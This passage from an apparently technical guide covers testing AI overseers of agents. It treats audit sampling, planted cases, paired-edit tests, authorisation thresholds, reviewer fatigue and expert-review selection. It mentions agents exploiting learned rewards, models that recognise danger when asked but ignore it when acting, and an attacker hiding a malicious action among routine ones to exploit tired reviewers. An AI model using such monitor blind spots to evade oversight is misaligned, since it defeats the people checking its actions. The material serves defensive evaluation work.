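The reviewers and experts disagree on 360 cases, and the overseer agrees with the reviewers on 316 of them (88%), which is strong evidence that it predicts approval. On the other 9,640 cases, a predictor of approval and a predictor of harm should give the same answer, so a good score there shows that the overseer is competent but not which of the two it predicts.

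The 80 harmful actions that reviewers approved are the most informative, but they are a small sample. If an overseer blocks 4 of them, its true blocking rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. The 280 harmless actions that reviewers refused are harder to interpret, because some may have been unauthorised or just clumsy, and an overseer could be right to block those.

The result can also go out of date if an agent trains against the overseer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) measured how well a learned reward agreed with expert judgments during reinforcement learning. Agreement fell as training went on, and tended to fall faster for rewards that were easier to exploit. Whoever runs the test therefore needs to repeat it on the agent's newest outputs.

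### Check the confident approvals

In the example, the 76 harmful actions that both the reviewers and the overseer let through probably have high approval scores, so a review of uncertain cases would miss them. To find them, the team has to give the experts a random sample of confident approvals.

If a fraction *p* of these approvals are harmful, the probability of finding no harm in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest harm rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

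*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and find no harm, the rate of harmful approvals is probably below 0.1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a million approvals could still include 1,000 harmful ones. If the experts recognise only 80% of the harms they see, the limit rises to 0.125%.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how severe the harm is. In the earlier example, where a harmful action lost 500 units, the harm rate had to be below 1 in 501. About 1,500 clean checks would establish that. If a harmful action lost 100,000 units instead, about 300,000 clean checks would be needed.

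Random checks are therefore a poor way to test for rare, severe harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the evidence from different tests. If a system's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 random tests with no harm reduce the odds that it has the higher rate by only 23%. Now suppose that 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones fail a targeted test. Passing it once cuts the odds that a system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were, and it would take about 4,400 of the random tests, all without harm, to shift the odds as much. But a test that safe and unsafe systems fail equally often provides no evidence about whether a system is safe, even if the failures look alarming. A good test for an overseer is one that a harm predictor would usually pass and an approval predictor would usually fail.

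### What planted cases can show

Planted cases are dangerous actions that the testers add themselves, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 paid testers. Because the testers know the right answers and can plant as many cases as they need, they can measure the miss rate without waiting for real accidents.

That miss rate doesn't measure how often danger occurs. If an overseer misses 20% of planted deletions and 1 in 10,000 real requests is a similar deletion, then 1 in 50,000 requests is a harmful deletion that gets through. The 1 in 10,000 figure has to come from another source, such as incident records. Like other synthetic tests, planted cases also leave out dangers nobody thought of, such as deleting a "tmp" folder that holds results.

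When the overseer is a person, planted cases should be about as hard as the real ones, because easy cases may only show that the person is minimally attentive. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined records of people labelling simple images. Nine of the labellers had passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session.

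A team that fine-tuned a model itself can sometimes make a rare failure more common to measure it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not an estimate of it. The method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's output scores until failures appear, then uses those failures to estimate the rate in the fine-tuned model. This is an extrapolation, so its accuracy depends on the assumed relationship between the failure rates of the altered and fine-tuned models.

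### Change one thing at a time

Paired changes give more direct evidence of what an overseer responds to. The testers first change something in a request that the reviewer would notice, such as the folder's name, without changing the consequences. Then they change the consequences without changing anything the reviewer would notice. Here are four versions of the request to empty a folder, with invented risk scores from two overseers that can both read the access records.

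| Folder name | Access records | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tmp" | Nobody has used it for a year | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "tmp" | Another team uses it every night | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| "results" | Nobody has used it for a year | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| "results" | Another team uses it every night | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Changing the name moves overseer A's score by 0.44 on average, while changing the access records moves it by 0.03. For overseer B, the figures are 0.08 and 0.69. Overseer A therefore behaves like an approval predictor and B like a harm predictor.

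The test works only if the overseer can see the changed fact and an ordinary reviewer would miss or ignore it. If the reviewer can see the access records too, an overseer that accurately predicts approval will also respond to them. If the overseer can't see the records, its score won't change, whether it tracks approval or harm.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) applied this design to a reward from a model trained to distinguish between two sources of answers. The researchers took 100 correct answers from each of several subjects, made some wrong with a minimal edit, such as changing "==" to "!=" in a program, and added a harmless line to the start of others. In every subject, making an answer wrong lowered the reward more than adding the line did. This is encouraging, but they tried only one fixed line per subject, and another superficial change might have had a larger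 effect.

Testers need to report how a judge responds to both irrelevant and relevant edits. Chen, Chen and colleagues call the share of verdicts that stay the same after an irrelevant edit *invariance*, and the share that change after a relevant edit *sensitivity*. A judge that always answers "safe" has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. They tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and human annotators decided which edits were relevant. When they set the judges' thresholds so that invariance was at least 0.90, invariance averaged 0.945 but sensitivity averaged only 0.319. Most tests of AI judges measure only invariance, so these judges would have looked very reliable on them.

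A score can also appear stable because nobody tested it. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model's preference between two answers changes when only the style of one changes. If the researchers can't produce a valid restyled version, the formula records a sensitivity of zero, the same as for a perfectly stable preference. A team that uses such a measure should count untested cases separately.

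The overseer should also face the same kind of decision in the test as in real use, because a model that can recognise danger when asked may still ignore it when it acts. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 300 pairs of situations that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy allowed an upload. When the models were asked whether to allow or block the action, they blocked it 53 to 73 percentage points more often in the unsafe version. When they were asked to choose what to do next, the fact changed how often they took the action by only 2 to 42 points. For one model, the difference was 58.8 points when it judged the action and 1.7 points when it chose what to do.

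Making an overseer harder to sway can also make it less likely to correct its own mistakes. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave AI judges an evidence-free hint about the verdict. The hint turned right verdicts into wrong ones 18% of the time and corrected wrong ones 30% of the time. A protective instruction reduced these figures to 5% and 12%.

### Estimate first, then apply a rule

If these tests show that an overseer confuses harm, approval and permission, its developers can have it estimate harm and authorisation separately and combine the two estimates with a written rule. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) explains why an overseer can't judge authorisation from the text of a command alone. A command to delete user number 7731 looks the same whether or not anybody had the authority to order it, so the overseer also needs a record of who permitted what.

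Let *H* be the expected harm of an action. Let *A* be the probability that everyone whose permission it needs has given it, knowing what the action will do. Let *F* be the probability that the action causes a harm no user may authorise, such as sending other people's passwords to a stranger. The rule is then:

1. If *F* is above a small limit, block the action, whatever the user says.
2. Otherwise, if *A* is below the level required for that amount of harm, *a*(*H*), ask the people whose permission is missing.
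3. Otherwise, allow it.

The required probability of authorisation, *a*(*H*), rises with the expected loss *H* and is always above zero. It might be, for example, 0.7 for actions with an expected loss of under an hour and 0.95 for anything worse. Emptying the "tmp" folder had an expected loss of 4 hours, so it would require 0.95. If the instruction "free up some space" makes authorisation only 60% likely, the agent has to ask. The developer's permission may not be enough, because the permission of anyone else who uses the folder also counts.

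*Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* describes a similar rule for OpenAI's Codex, but that rule requires sufficient authorisation only for high-risk actions. This lets the reviewer accept low risk in place of permission, as Yang and colleagues observed. Keeping *a*(*H*) above zero prevents this.

The model should make its estimates before it is told the consequences of errors. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), an article about configuring Codex, reports an experiment by Kudum and colleagues with AI code reviewers. The reviewers' stated probability that a code change would fail shifted by up to 9.6 percentage points when they were told the consequences of a mistake, although the code and the evidence were the same. If ordinary software applies the thresholds afterwards, information about consequences can't distort the estimates.

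Each part of the rule can fail, and some failures are visible in the logs. If the estimate of *A* is too high, the logs will contain harmful actions for which the recorded permission is a vague sentence or an earlier approval of something similar. If the list of forbidden harms is too broad, users will rephrase the same request several times or turn the overseer off. An estimate of *H* that is too low is much harder to spot, because the log will show a low-risk, authorised action that went ahead, just as it would if the estimate were right. Only outcomes or expert checks can reveal the error.

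### When to ask a person

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing this requirement as an agent proves reliable. The evidence of reliability has to be about whether the agent's actions cause harm, because a long run of approvals may only show that the reviewer has stopped reading what they approve.

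An interruption is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. OpenAI uses a similar calculation to decide which comments its AI code reviewer should make, subtracting the burden of human checking and false alarms from the expected saving. In the "tmp" case, if a developer who sees only the folder's name would stop 1 in 20 harmful deletions, asking the developer saves 5% of the expected 4-hour loss, or 12 minutes. If the other team would answer 9 times out of 10, asking in the company chat saves 3.6 hours. The value of asking therefore depends heavily on whether the person knows something that the overseer doesn't.

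People also get tired. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests and then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With *C* = 25, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions, chosen by risk score, let 42% through. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. The simulation's results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, so they show only what could happen. In real logs, fatigue would appear as approvals that get faster and more frequent over a session while the requests stay the same.

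Mou and colleagues trained a system to account for changes in a person's reliability when deciding whether to defer, or hand a case to that person. On image labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that treated reliability as constant. The gains were similar with the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. But the system learns about a person only from the cases it sends them. If it rarely defers, it can't detect that the person has recovered, and the deferral rate in the log will stay low. It also needs some evidence other than reviewers' agreement to tell when the person was right.

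### Why confidence is a poor way to choose

The simplest way to divide the work between an AI and a person is to use the AI's answer when it is confident and the person's answer otherwise, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls confidence-based hybridisation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The combination was only slightly more accurate than the AI alone, at 69.3% compared with 68.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence didn't help identify them because it was about the same on right and wrong answers.

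In a larger study, people had more to contribute, but the researchers still couldn't find a reliable way to use it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model 65.3%. Always picking whichever was right would have given 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, even the best selection rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources for every question.

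Showing people the AI's suggestions made their judgments less useful as a check. On questions the AI got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when they could see three candidate answers from the same model. Different people worked with and without help, so this wasn't a strict experiment, but it suggests that reviewers should record their decisions before seeing the overseer's.

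If people review only the cases where the overseer is unsure, the log will contain many corrections to those cases and none to the confident ones. The confident ones will then look safe even if the overseer is wrong about them.

### Choosing cases for expert review

Experts can check only a small share of cases, so the choice of cases matters. One option is the conflict-based method that Liu and colleagues proposed in December 2025. For each prompt, it samples several answers (eight in the main comparison) and calculates

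conflict = | (*r* − mean of *r*) / SD of *r* − (*l* − mean of *l*) / SD of *l* |,

where *r* is the reward for an answer, *l* is the logarithm of its probability under the language model, and SD is the standard deviation across the sampled answers. An answer whose reward is 2 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1.5 below has a conflict score of 3.5. The method keeps prompts on which the two models rank the answers very differently and the average conflict is high. It then uses feedback on those answers to retrain the reward model.

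The researchers compared this with getting feedback on the same number of randomly chosen answers. These are the results at the strictest conflict threshold they report for each task.

| Extra feedback | Helpfulness score (higher is better) | Harmfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.32 | 3.92 |
| Random answers | 1.03 | −0.64 |
| Answers with high conflict | 3.36 | −2.90 |

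Stricter thresholds selected fewer answers but gave better results on both tasks. However, other AI models provided the "human" feedback, and in this comparison the same kind of model also provided the scores. The advantage remained when GPT-4o gave the feedback instead, but nobody tested the method with real experts.

A team could apply the same idea to an overseer by sending experts the cases where an approval predictor and a harm predictor disagree most. This would find actions that look fine to reviewers but have worrying access records, though it would miss harms that both predictors overlook. The predictors might disagree less from month to month, either because they were improving or because they were learning the same mistake.

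Random checks can tell these explanations apart, so experts have to spend some of their time on them. With 400 expert reviews a month, for example, a team might use 200 for conflicts and 200 for randomly chosen confident approvals. It should estimate the harm rate from the random half only, since the conflicts are unusual by design. After 15 months with no harmful cases in that half, the team would have its 3,000 clean checks, provided neither the overseer nor the agents had changed.
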